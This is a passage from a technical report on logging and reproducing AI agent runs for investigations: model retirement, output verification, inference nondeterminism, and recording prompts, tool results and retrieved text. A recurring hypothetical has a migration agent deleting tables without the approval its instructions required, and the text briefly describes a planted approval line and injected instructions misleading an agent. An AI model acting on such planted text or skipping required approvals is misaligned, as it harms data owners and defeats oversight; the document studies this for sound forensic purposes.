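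To find out whether a bug affected a call, the investigator would need to know which server and software version handled it, and normally only the provider has that information. A customer can compare the time of the call with public incident reports, such as Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), but these do not identify which individual requests a bug affected.

### Retired models

A snapshot name is no use for recomputation once nobody can run the weights. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after retirement. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. If the migration had run on that model in November and the company had discovered the missing tables in December, it could no longer have sent requests to the model named in its log.

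OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialized versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. Customers' fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they were built on.

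A model may remain available after its developer retires it. Amazon Bedrock and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still run there. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app and, on request, to developers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise the same for other models.

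All of these arrangements let a customer get new outputs from an old model, but recomputing a past call requires the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI's deprecation terms contain no similar promise.

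Only Anthropic, or someone it gave access to, could run its preserved weights for an investigator. It has not promised to do so, and its commitment to preserve the weights does not mention the serving software. Old weights may need changes before they run on new systems, and those changes could introduce further differences. With an open model, anyone who has kept the files and can match their hashes to the log can repeat the computation without the developer's help.

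### Testing whether a model produced a recorded output

An investigator who receives a set of weights from a provider still needs to test whether those weights produced the tokens in the log. TOPLOC (Ong et al.) relies on a small fingerprint that the provider stores during the original call. After every 32 generated tokens, the serving software takes the vector from the model's last layer, selects its 128 largest values and encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial. Each polynomial takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all of an 8-billion-parameter model's last-layer vectors for the same 32 tokens. A 3,000-token response would need about 24 KB.

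To check the fingerprint, the verifier runs the claimed weights over the recorded tokens and compares the same 128 values. Ong and colleagues use the largest values because rounding affects them least. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents don't match, or if the mantissas differ too much.

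In Ong and colleagues' tests, at most 28 exponents differed when the same model ran on different GPUs or attention code, while at least 125 differed when a different model had produced the text. TOPLOC also detected hidden changes to the prompt. Adding a short instruction to praise tacos in every response made at least 67 exponents differ. The method made no errors in these tests. It should also detect a leftover cache like the one in Zhang and Yang's experiment, because the stored fingerprint would reflect tokens missing from the transcript. However, Ong and colleagues did not test this.

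They expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits to be much harder to detect, and found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations. A dishonest provider could also generate the text with a cheaper model, then run the advertised model over it and store a valid fingerprint. A match therefore shows that the claimed weights processed the recorded tokens, but not that they generated them.

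Token-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, tests the choice of tokens directly and needs no stored fingerprint. It does need the seed, which was unnecessary for recovering the state. For each token i in the vocabulary, common serving software computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number that the seed determines. The software picks the token with the highest z. The verifier repeats the calculation with the claimed weights and measures how far the logged token falls below the highest z. If the two tokens match, the gap is zero. With the correct weights, settings and seed, over 98% of tokens matched. The rest differed because of rounding, which usually left only two or three plausible tokens.

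Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. It could tell 4-bit weights from the original 16-bit ones almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output, but needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit KV cache. It also detected simulated sampling bugs, which a fingerprint of the model's activity cannot do. It was less reliable when the researchers pooled results from different hardware. In that case, the standard score failed to detect that Qwen3-30B-A3B was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

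A delete command might be only 20 tokens long, too short for this test. If the test included the 3,000 hidden reasoning tokens before it, the investigator could probably detect heavily compressed weights. To detect subtler changes, the investigator would have to combine many calls, and the result would then apply to the service as a whole rather than to the call that deleted the tables.

Their second method, Activation-DiFR, stores a few numbers computed from the model's internal vectors and does not need the seed. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and used 25 to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show how the tokens were chosen, so the researchers recommend using both of their methods where confidence matters most.

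These checks are practical where the verifier has the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model with the help of untrusted outside computers and used TOPLOC to check their work up to 100 times faster than they produced it. An outsider cannot use TOPLOC or DiFR on a closed model. Zero-knowledge proofs can verify a calculation without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would need about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, and 18 days to check it.

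Later work aims to reduce the computation needed to check a model without disclosing it. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider stores the values passed between blocks of layers, along with their hashes, and the customer recomputes a selected block inside a protected area of a processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to the advertised weights, so that later checks are very likely to expose a different model. Under an earlier scheme, a provider could serve customers with a cheaper model and answer the verifier's questions with the advertised one. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) addresses this by requiring the provider to commit to a record of the model's internal activity before it learns what the verifier will check.

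Other methods need only the model's outputs. *One Token Is Enough* distinguishes models by the numbers they favor when asked for a "random" one. A customer could run this kind of test regularly and keep the results with the agent's logs. That would give some evidence of which model was served under a given name in a given week, but it could not establish which model answered a particular call.

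## Sampling seeds and numerical reproducibility

Suppose the company ran the migration agent on its own servers and kept the weights, the software version, the sampling settings and the seed. Running the third session again still probably wouldn't produce the same delete command if the server was also handling other requests, because the seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities that the software compares them with.

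### From scores to a token

At each step the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software divides the scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

where ℓᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over all tokens. Return to the moment after the row counts match, and assume that only two tokens are in contention. The token that begins a message to Keller has a score of 2.405, and the token that begins the delete command has a score of 2.000. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.600 and 0.400. The message token would have a probability of 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.55 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, the software makes no draw and takes the token with the highest score.

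Otherwise, the random draw determines which token is chosen. If the draw is 0.5995, the agent writes to Keller, because 0.5995 is below the message token's probability of 0.600. Suppose the company runs the session again with the same seed and gets the same draw, but the message token's score is 2.401 instead of 2.405. Its probability is then 0.599, which is below the draw, so the agent deletes the tables.

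A shift of 0.001 in the token probabilities changes the chosen token only about once in a thousand draws, but agents generate thousands of tokens. If the probabilities shifted by that much at every step, two runs of 3,000 tokens with identical random draws would have about a 5% chance of matching to the end. Software that samples by adding random noise to the scores has the same problem, because a small change in the scores can change which token ranks highest.

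Sometimes the seed doesn't determine which token is sampled. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the standard sampling function in PyTorch, which most serving software is built on, is nondeterministic when a server processes requests in batches. SGLang added a sampler that computes each request's noise from a hash of that request's seed.

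### Why the scores change

Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. BF16, the 16-bit number format in which many servers run models, is slightly less precise than three significant digits. Between 2 and 4, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.016 apart, so a change from 2.405 to 2.401 is smaller than one rounding step.

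The order of the additions depends on what else the server is doing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to batching, in which a server processes several requests together. In a large batch, each GPU core can compute a whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results, which changes where rounding happens. Servers also process long prompts in pieces and reuse cached ones, which can change the order again.

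The customer's log contains none of the other requests in the batch. To the customer, the batch size is effectively random, even though the server would produce identical outputs if it received exactly the same requests in the same arrangement.

Another common explanation is that cores add their parts in whatever order they finish. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, arguing that generating text with a language model does not normally involve such additions. It also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. If the lab is right, a provider could record which requests it processed together and how it divided the work, then repeat the whole batch later. That record would include other customers' data, so an investigator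 working for one customer is unlikely to see it.

In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, other requests can change the results by more than rounding differences. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Vosti* that some designs limit how many tokens a sub-network accepts, so the calculation for one request can depend on the tokens in another.

### A thousand runs at temperature 0

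Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The temperature was 0, so there were no random draws. The outputs still included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". This was the first split, so most of the 80 versions must have separated later.

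The lab then switched to batch-invariant code, which performs each request's additions in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 texts matched. The hardest part to change was attention, where the model combines information from earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary code might split the sum into four parts of 250 tokens because four parts suit the current load. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of 256, with the remaining 232 tokens in a last part, so the load no longer affects how the sum is split.

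This batch-invariant code is slower. In a separate test on one GPU, the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each with ordinary vLLM. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42, which is 62% longer than ordinary vLLM.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both programs now offer batch-invariant calculation as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta feature for recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware and lists the models its developers have tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. It warns that the mode may be slower but gives no figure. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, this mode is the only way to get reproducible results from a running server, and the results are reproducible only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

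SGLang has a similar option. When it launched in September 2025, LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% with two of the three available versions of the attention code, and 45 to 55% with the third. LMSYS recommended the option mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

More recently, Qin and colleagues built a serving program, Vosti, and proved mathematically that batching and caching do not change its results under a fixed configuration. In simulated agent sessions with long prompts and several turns, Vosti was between 1.14 and 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than ordinary vLLM. The batch-invariant mode therefore took at least 14% longer than ordinary vLLM, and more than twice as long in the worst case. SGLang's deterministic mode was faster than Vosti.

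Enforcing determinism can also slow requests that don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower code and throughput fell by 56%. The paper proposes generating text with the fast code and checking it against a deterministic calculation, so that only the requests that need determinism incur the overhead.

These modes also do not cover every model. Qin and colleagues ran the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes and compared the scores bit by bit. With Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 296 comparisons. With Gemma 3-4B, it matched in 193 or 242, depending on the attention code. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug. A company relying on one of these modes would still have to test it on its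 own model.

The log should also include the seed when nobody has chosen one. vLLM uses 0 by default, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives 42 as the default for deterministic mode. An SGLang request can have its own seed even when that mode is off, but rounding can still change the result in that case.

### Changing the GPU or the number format

A company that repeats a run months later may have to use different hardware. Yuan and colleagues, who presented their study at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU (the A100 and the L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The temperature was always 0. These are the results in BF16 for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

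| Model | Type | Standard deviation of accuracy, percentage points | Standard deviation of answer length, tokens | Average position of first difference, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 9.15 | 9,190 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 4.60 | 9,349 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 1.71 | 211 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ordinary | 1.92 | 119 | 22 |

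Part of the difference in length arises because the test allowed the reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others 2,048. With only 30 problems, a few changed answers also move the accuracy a lot. But both reasoning models gave different outputs on every problem in at least some set-ups, and the differences began early.

One of Yuan and colleagues' examples shows how two runs diverge. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the chosen word changed and the two answers continued from different words.

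The effects of the individual settings were less regular. The probabilities varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, and slightly more with small batches than with large ones. Using four GPUs instead of two generally increased the variation on the L40S, but had no consistent effect on the A100.

More precise arithmetic helped much more than any of these settings. With FP32, a 32-bit format, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave identical outputs for every AIME problem in all 12 set-ups, but its outputs still differed on 24% of the hardest coding problems. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. To reduce the extra memory use, Yuan and colleagues stored the weights in 16 bits and converted them to 32 bits just before each calculation.

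*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also includes a newer GPU, the H100, in its comparison. With BF16 and a temperature of 0, between 31 and 100% of problems produced different tokens on at least two of the three GPU types. With FP32 calculations, at most 0.51% did. Cooper and colleagues then fixed the order of the additions in the model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens. Those layers then gave identical bits on all three GPUs, and only one problem across all the tests still produced a different token.

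They also measured the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens. It was within 0.1 at about 1% of positions and within 0.001 at about one in 10,000. Reducing rounding error tenfold therefore cuts the number of changed tokens to about a tenth, but only an exact match prevents changes entirely.

A change in the prompt can look like a hardware difference. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a test ran past midnight, identical requests were converted into different input tokens, and Cooper and colleagues saw apparent divergence of up to 37.6% in cases that otherwise had none. A company that regenerated the migration from logged text a month later could also mistake a changed date for a hardware difference. A log of the tokens would reveal the change.

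### Repeating an agent's run

Small differences have more chances to change the outcome when a model runs as an agent, because a changed token can lead to a different tool call. *Replayable Financial Agents* analyzes 2,957 runs on two invented office tasks, sorting compliance alerts and handling faulty data records. It measures how often all runs of a case ended in the same decision and how often they all called the same tools in the same order.

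Over three runs per case, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision on 84% of the data cases but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. On the compliance cases, the figures were 82% and 44%. In three compliance cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the reverse pattern, always calling the same tools in the same order but not always reaching the same decision.

Runs can make the same decision and still differ in ways an investigator would care about. In one data case, all three Claude runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only one called the tool that escalates a problem to a person. In the migration, the equivalent would be if several reruns all deleted the tables but only one had written to Keller.

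Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model run locally at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, was much more consistent. It repeated both its decision and its tool sequence across eight runs on every compliance case and on 94% of the data cases. Eight runs are a harder test than three because a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer in all three runs for 73% of cases, but in all eight runs for only 43%.

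The Claude results reflect random sampling as well as rounding error. The logs recorded a temperature of 0, but the software had left the temperature out of its requests to Anthropic, so the models ran at the provider's default. Anyone trying to reproduce those runs from the logs would have used the wrong setting. A harness should record both its configured settings and the requests it sends.

### Seeds on hosted services

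Customers of a hosted model usually can't choose batch-invariant code or the type of GPU. They can at most send a seed, and providers promise little about its effect.

OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the Chat Completions interface as non-deterministic by default, with a seed that gives some control. In an archived guide, OpenAI promises only a "best effort", with "mostly" identical outputs as long as the system_fingerprint label stays the same. Changes to its infrastructure may alter that label a few times a year.

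Agents may not have access to this seed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026 with tool calling available only through its newer Responses interface. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that Responses has no seed setting and that the one in Chat Completions is marked as deprecated. This is not an official statement, and seed support also varies by model. If the user is right, a company that builds a tool-using agent on GPT-6.2 cannot set a seed.

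Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, offers a seed as a preview feature. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* is franker than OpenAI about the results, describing some variability as "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match and warning that longer outputs are generally less deterministic. Google's Gemini interface also accepts a seed, but Anthropic does not appear to offer one.

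### The error in a recomputation

Rounding also affects recomputation, but less than it affects regeneration. When a regenerated run picks a different token, that token enters the context, and every later step works from a different text. The agent may then call another tool, receive another result and never return to the recorded path. In a recomputation, the software takes each token from the log, whatever probability it now calculates for that token. Small errors in the cached keys and values still carry forward, but the text remains the same as in the log.

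Karvonen and colleagues found a match rate of over 98% with the correct seed. If each token had a 2% chance of a mismatch, a regenerated run would diverge from the recorded one after about 50 tokens on average.

Qin and colleagues tested how often a recomputation is exact. They had a model generate a response one token at a time, then gave a separate copy of the server the prompt and successive portions of that response, and compared the scores at each position:

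| Serving program and mode | Attention code | Llama 3.1-8B, exact matches out of 384 | Gemma 3-4B, exact matches out of 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | FlashAttention 3 | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, ordinary | FlashAttention 3 | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 3 | 3 |
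| Vosti | Triton | 384 | 384 |

With ordinary vLLM, most of the recomputed scores differed from the originals even on the same type of GPU. One reason is that a server processes a recorded text in large pieces but generates a new one token by token, and the two methods can group the additions differently. SGLang's deterministic mode with Triton passed all the batch tests on Llama but almost none of the recomputation tests, so a mode that makes regeneration reliable does not necessarily make recomputation exact. Recurrent layers, like those in Qwen3.5, have a similar problem because their formulas for processing text in pieces and token by token are mathematically equivalent but round differently.

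The table counts exact matches and does not show how large the errors were. Cooper and colleagues measured this by comparing the gap between the top two scores on different GPUs for as long as both runs had produced the same tokens. An investigator recomputing a run on another type of GPU would face a similar situation. In BF16, the gap changed by a median of 0.063. In the migration example, a change of that size would move the message token's probability from 0.600 to about 0.585 or 0.615. With FP32 calculations in both runs, the median change was below 0.00004.

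Yuan and colleagues found that, before the outputs diverged, the probability of the chosen token had an average standard deviation of roughly 0.002 to 0.006 across set-ups in BF16, so the shift of 0.001 in the earlier example is modest. Thinking Machines Lab compared two programs used in training, one that generates text and another that recomputes the probabilities. The KL divergence between them, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. For a choice between two tokens, a divergence of 0.001 corresponds to one token's probability shifting from 0.600 to about 0.578. The divergence fell to zero once the lab made the two programs match bit for bit.

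Errors of this size would rarely change an investigator's conclusion. If the recomputed probability of the message token is 0.585, the model still favored writing to Keller, but at 0.501 the investigator can't tell which token was more likely in the original run. Medians and averages also conceal larger errors at some positions, such as the near-total disagreements that Yao and colleagues found. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small error can send a token through a different sub-network, so it is worth keeping the routing record that *Miles v0.1* stores.

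An investigator can estimate the uncertainty by recomputing the important steps several times with different batch sizes and, if possible, on different GPUs. Switching to FP32 would make the results agree more closely with one another, but it would not reproduce the rounding errors of the original BF16 run, which may have determined which of two nearly tied tokens ranked higher.

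## Recording system prompts, tool outputs and retrieved documents

A sentence missing from the recorded input could change the recomputed probability of the delete command much more than rounding error, which might move it by a percentage point or two. Before recomputing anything, the investigator has to check that the log contains everything the model received for that call, including the engineer's condition about Marta Keller if it was still in the input.

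### How the harness assembles a request

For the call that led to the deletion, the harness starts with a system prompt, often a template with blanks for details such as the date and the database name. It adds a description of each tool and any rule files, which are text files of standing instructions in the project folder. It then adds the user's message, the saved note and summary from earlier sessions, passages from the company's documents, and the results of the tool calls so far. The harness sends all of this to the provider as one request.

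The company could keep the template, the rule files and the documents, and try to rebuild the request from them later. It would also need to know which version of each file the harness read, what the harness put in the template's blanks, what it cut and which optional parts it loaded.

It is easy to get the optional parts of a prompt wrong when reconstructing it. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, developers can limit a rule file to certain paths so that Claude Code loads it only when relevant. Suppose the company had a rule against dropping tables without the data owner's approval, and had limited it to files in the migrations folder. An agent that ran the delete command from the shell, without opening any of those files, might never have received the rule.

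Settings and skill files (reusable instructions for particular tasks) can also change during a session. Anthropic offers an event that fires when another program or an editor modifies these files, and a company can use it to log the changes.

The safest record is the whole request, saved just before it leaves the harness. LangWatch, a vendor of monitoring software, lists a Claude Code setting that exports the request and response of every model call.

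To save space, the company can store each part of a request once under its hash. If the system prompt and tool descriptions take up 40 KB, saving them with each of 200 calls would take 8 MB. Saving them once and adding a 32-byte hash to each call's record would take less than 50 KB. The record must also keep the order of the parts and any text the harness put between them.

Hashing each part of a request separately is more useful than hashing the whole request at once. ActiveGraph, Nakajima's system, computes a single hash over the system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. If two requests have different hashes, an investigator knows that something changed but not which part. Shah and Kathrotia recommend hashing each rule file, tool description and recalled memory as the harness loads it. In their tests, the resulting record took a median of 12.5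 microseconds to produce and averaged 499 bytes.

### Text that the provider adds or removes

Even the full request omits some of the model's context, because Anthropic's server adds a special system prompt whenever a customer gives a Claude model any tools. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts the prompt's length at 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and at 496 for Haiku 4.5, or 588 if the developer forces the model to use a tool, but does not give the wording. The customer pays for these tokens, so a change in the input count for an identical request would show that the hidden text had changed length.

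A provider can also remove text before the prompt reaches the model. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that clears old tool results on the server. By default, it starts once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each older result with a placeholder. The customer's software still holds the full history and keeps sending it. A framework's database can also differ from what the model received. Agno, which makes software for building agents, stores a run's history independently of Anthropic's edits.

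This could mislead an investigator of the migration. Suppose the agent read its plan file at the start of the third session, and the file's text, including the full condition about Keller, entered the context as a tool result. If the agent then made dozens of long queries, the server would have cleared that result before the delete command, but the company's log of the request would still contain it.

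The response includes the number of tool uses and input tokens the server cleared, but doesn't identify which ones. Because the server clears the oldest results first, the investigator can probably use the order of the calls and the editing settings, which can exempt particular tools, to work out which results were cleared, but only the provider can supply the exact tokens.

### What to record for each tool call

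| Field | What it would show in the migration |
|---|---|
| Tool, version and arguments | The exact delete command and the server it ran on |
| Full result | Everything the copying command printed |
| Result sent to the model | The same output after the harness shortened or reformatted it |
| Truncation | Which part the harness cut, and the original length |
| Errors and exit status | Whether the copying command failed partway |
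| Start and end times | Whether the row count came before the last rows arrived |
| Position in the context | Which results the model had when it issued the delete command |
| Approval | Who allowed the call, and when |

When the harness shortens a tool's output, the log needs to include both the full and the shortened versions. Suppose the copying command printed 5,000 lines, with a warning on line 2,600 that some rows had failed, and the harness passed only the first and last 200 lines to the model. An investigator would need the full output to learn about the warning, and the shortened output to avoid concluding that the model had ignored it.

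Logging software may itself shorten or omit content. When a company turns on logging of tool content in Claude Code, the software truncates each value at 60 KB by default and records the original length. It produces no output record for a call that raises an error or for a repeat reading of an unchanged file. The model may well have seen an error message when the call failed, so an investigator should not treat a missing record as an empty result.

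Timestamps don't establish the order in which results appear in the model's context. If the model makes three queries at once, they can finish in one order and their results can appear in another. The log should record each result's position in the context as well as its time.

Approvals are especially important here because the engineer's condition required one. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the program flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

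The harness should also record where each piece of text came from, because text can contain false claims about its source. If a comment in the customer table read "Marta Keller has approved deletion", the model might treat it as the confirmation it was waiting for. In the same study, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the call that produced it fixed this. In the migration, such a link would show that the supposed approval came from a database query, not from Keller.

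Calling a tool again can't replace a missing result. A row count on the deleted tables would now return an error, and a web page or inbox might have changed. *Replayable Financial Agents* notes that when an agent calls its tools again, differences between runs can come from the agent, the tools' new responses, or both. If a tool changes anything, the company also has to restore the earlier state before each rerun.

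A summary of the result is not enough either. "Row counts match" might summarize an output that listed 14 tables and marked two as skipped. An investigator with only the summary could not tell whether the model had seen the word "skipped", and could not use the summary to recompute the model's internal state, because the model had read different text.

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much these details help. They made 240 test runs, half with deliberate faults such as injected instructions and dropped constraints, and tried to trace each fault to the step that caused it. Using only a log of tool calls, they identified the right step in 16.7% of the faulty runs. Using their full records, which also cover memory, summaries and rollbacks, they identified it in 98.3%. When they removed the fields linking each piece of text to its source, the figure fell to 48.3%. They designed both the faults and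 the record format, so the full format would probably do less well on real incidents, but the large drop suggests that source links are worth keeping.

### Retrieved documents

Before a model call, an agent often searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the context. In a common setup, the company first splits its documents into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These vectors form an index. At run time, the software converts the query into a vector in the same way and finds the passages with the closest vectors. It may then reorder them with another model. The harness trims the top few to fit the context and inserts them.

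Any of these stages could keep the no-deletion rule from reaching the agent. Suppose the company's wiki required the data owner's approval for every deletion. The agent might have searched for "compare row counts after migration", which is unrelated to approval. The index might have predated the rule. Or the passage containing the rule might have ranked fourth when the harness inserted only the top three.

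Of this record, the investigator needs only the inserted text to recover the model's state. The query, any filters, the versions of the index and embedding model, and the ranked list with its scores help explain why the rule was missing. The list should extend a little below the cutoff so that it includes the passage in fourth place. In *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Chawla and Koul (2026) advise keeping the retrieved passages along with the model version and the build number of the agent's code.

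Logs also need to record the web page text that entered the model's context, because a link doesn't show which part of the page the model received. Anthropic's web-fetch tool has a setting that limits how much of a page enters the context, and its pricing page estimates that a 500 KB research paper takes up about 125,000 tokens. With a limit of 25,000 tokens, at most a fifth of the paper could reach the model.

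### Copies, hashes and links

| What the log keeps | Source unchanged | Source edited later | Source deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the inserted text | Text available | Text available | Text available |
| Hash and pointer | Text available, and the hash proves it is the same | Edit detectable, but old text available only from an archive | Text lost unless an archive has it |
| URL only | Text available, but nothing proves it is the same | New text may pass for the old | Text lost |

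A hash can't restore a lost document, so a logged hash is most useful when the company also keeps old versions of its documents, as software teams do with their code. An investigator can then hash each archived version of a rule file until one matches the logged hash.

The hash has to cover exactly what the harness inserted, because a hash of a whole wiki page will not match one passage from it. A hash can also reveal a short text, since anyone can hash "approved" and "not approved" and see which one matches. For sensitive identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest a keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute.

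One design keeps hashes and pointers in the log and the full text in a separate store with restricted access. At about 512 bytes per record, a run with 1,000 records produces about half a megabyte of log. The company still has to pay for the separate store and keep it for as long as it might need to investigate.

Full copies may contain passwords and personal data, so some recorders remove these before saving. *NovaFabric* describes an open-source recorder for agent runs and reports that, in a September 2026 evaluation, it removed all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. Redaction protects people who appear in the logs, but it replaces tokens that the model received. If the company might need to recompute a run exactly, it should keep an encrypted original under tighter access than the redacted copy.

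Screenshots take the most storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving them for a 1,000-step run takes between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes. The harness can often fetch command output again while the file or table is unchanged, but it can't fetch an earlier view of a changing screen. Text extracted from the image is a poor substitute, because a screenshot can contain instructions that never appear in a text log. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which agents clicked on deceptive pop-ups in most trials.

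One suggestion for saving space is to store only cropped regions of screenshots or the differences between successive frames. Differences can restore the full image if the compression is lossless. A crop might show which button the agent clicked, but it omits the rest of the image, which is needed to recompute the agent's state. If the harness shrinks an image before sending it to the model, the log should keep the smaller version because that is what the model received.

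### How record-and-playback tools work

Developers use record-and-playback tools mainly for testing, but some of the recordings can also be used as evidence. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes such a tool in cagent, an agent program now called Docker Agent. When the developer turns on recording with a command-line option, a proxy between the agent and the AI provider forwards each request and saves it with the response in a readable text file called a cassette. The proxy leaves out the headers that contain access keys.

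During playback, the proxy finds the recorded request that matches each new one and returns its saved response. OpenAI gives every tool call a random identifier, which would prevent a match, so cagent converts the identifiers to a standard form before comparing requests.

For the migration, a cassette would contain the full request that led to the delete command. The investigator could open the file and search for "Keller" without playing it back. Playback would be useful for other tasks, such as checking whether a repaired harness would now include the condition.

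The proxy intercepts only traffic with the AI provider. Chawla and Koul point out that a network recorder misses document searches, tools and memory access that run inside the agent's own program. The cassette contains the results of these operations if the harness includes them in a later request, but it doesn't contain the search ranking or any text that the harness cut.

Docker's documentation describes playback of AI responses but does not mention replacing tool results, so playback presumably runs the actual tools. ZenML, which makes a similar replay tool, says that tool calls currently go to live tools by default. If the company had restored its source tables from a backup, a careless playback could delete them again.

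Live tools also make playback fail. In the September evaluation of NovaFabric, all 10 test scenarios ran without contacting a live model, but only 2 of the 10 tool-using workloads finished. The others failed because the recorder did not yet supply recorded tool results. The *NovaFabric* report of October 2026 describes a newer version that supplies recorded results for tools connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents) and for other tools that the developer declares. The newer version stops at the first divergence. The project has not yet repeated its evaluation with this version.

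Chronicle, from Chawla and Koul, records inside the program instead of on the network. The developer marks functions that call a model, use a tool or choose the next step, and Chronicle saves each one's inputs and outputs. This adds about 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible next to a model call. A function the developer forgot to mark runs live during playback. Chronicle also does not capture tool calls that run in parallel, and playback can't faithfully reproduce a function that reads something outside its recorded input, such as one that checks a clock or counts the rows in a database.

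Repeated calls with the same arguments can also be hard to tell apart. Nakajima's ActiveGraph labels each tool result with the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. If the migration agent ran the same row count before and after copying the last batch, both results would have the same label, and only their position in the log would distinguish them. When replaying a run, Chronicle numbers the calls and returns the third recorded result for the third call. It raises an error if the number of calls changes, but it can miss a change in the order of calls to different functions.

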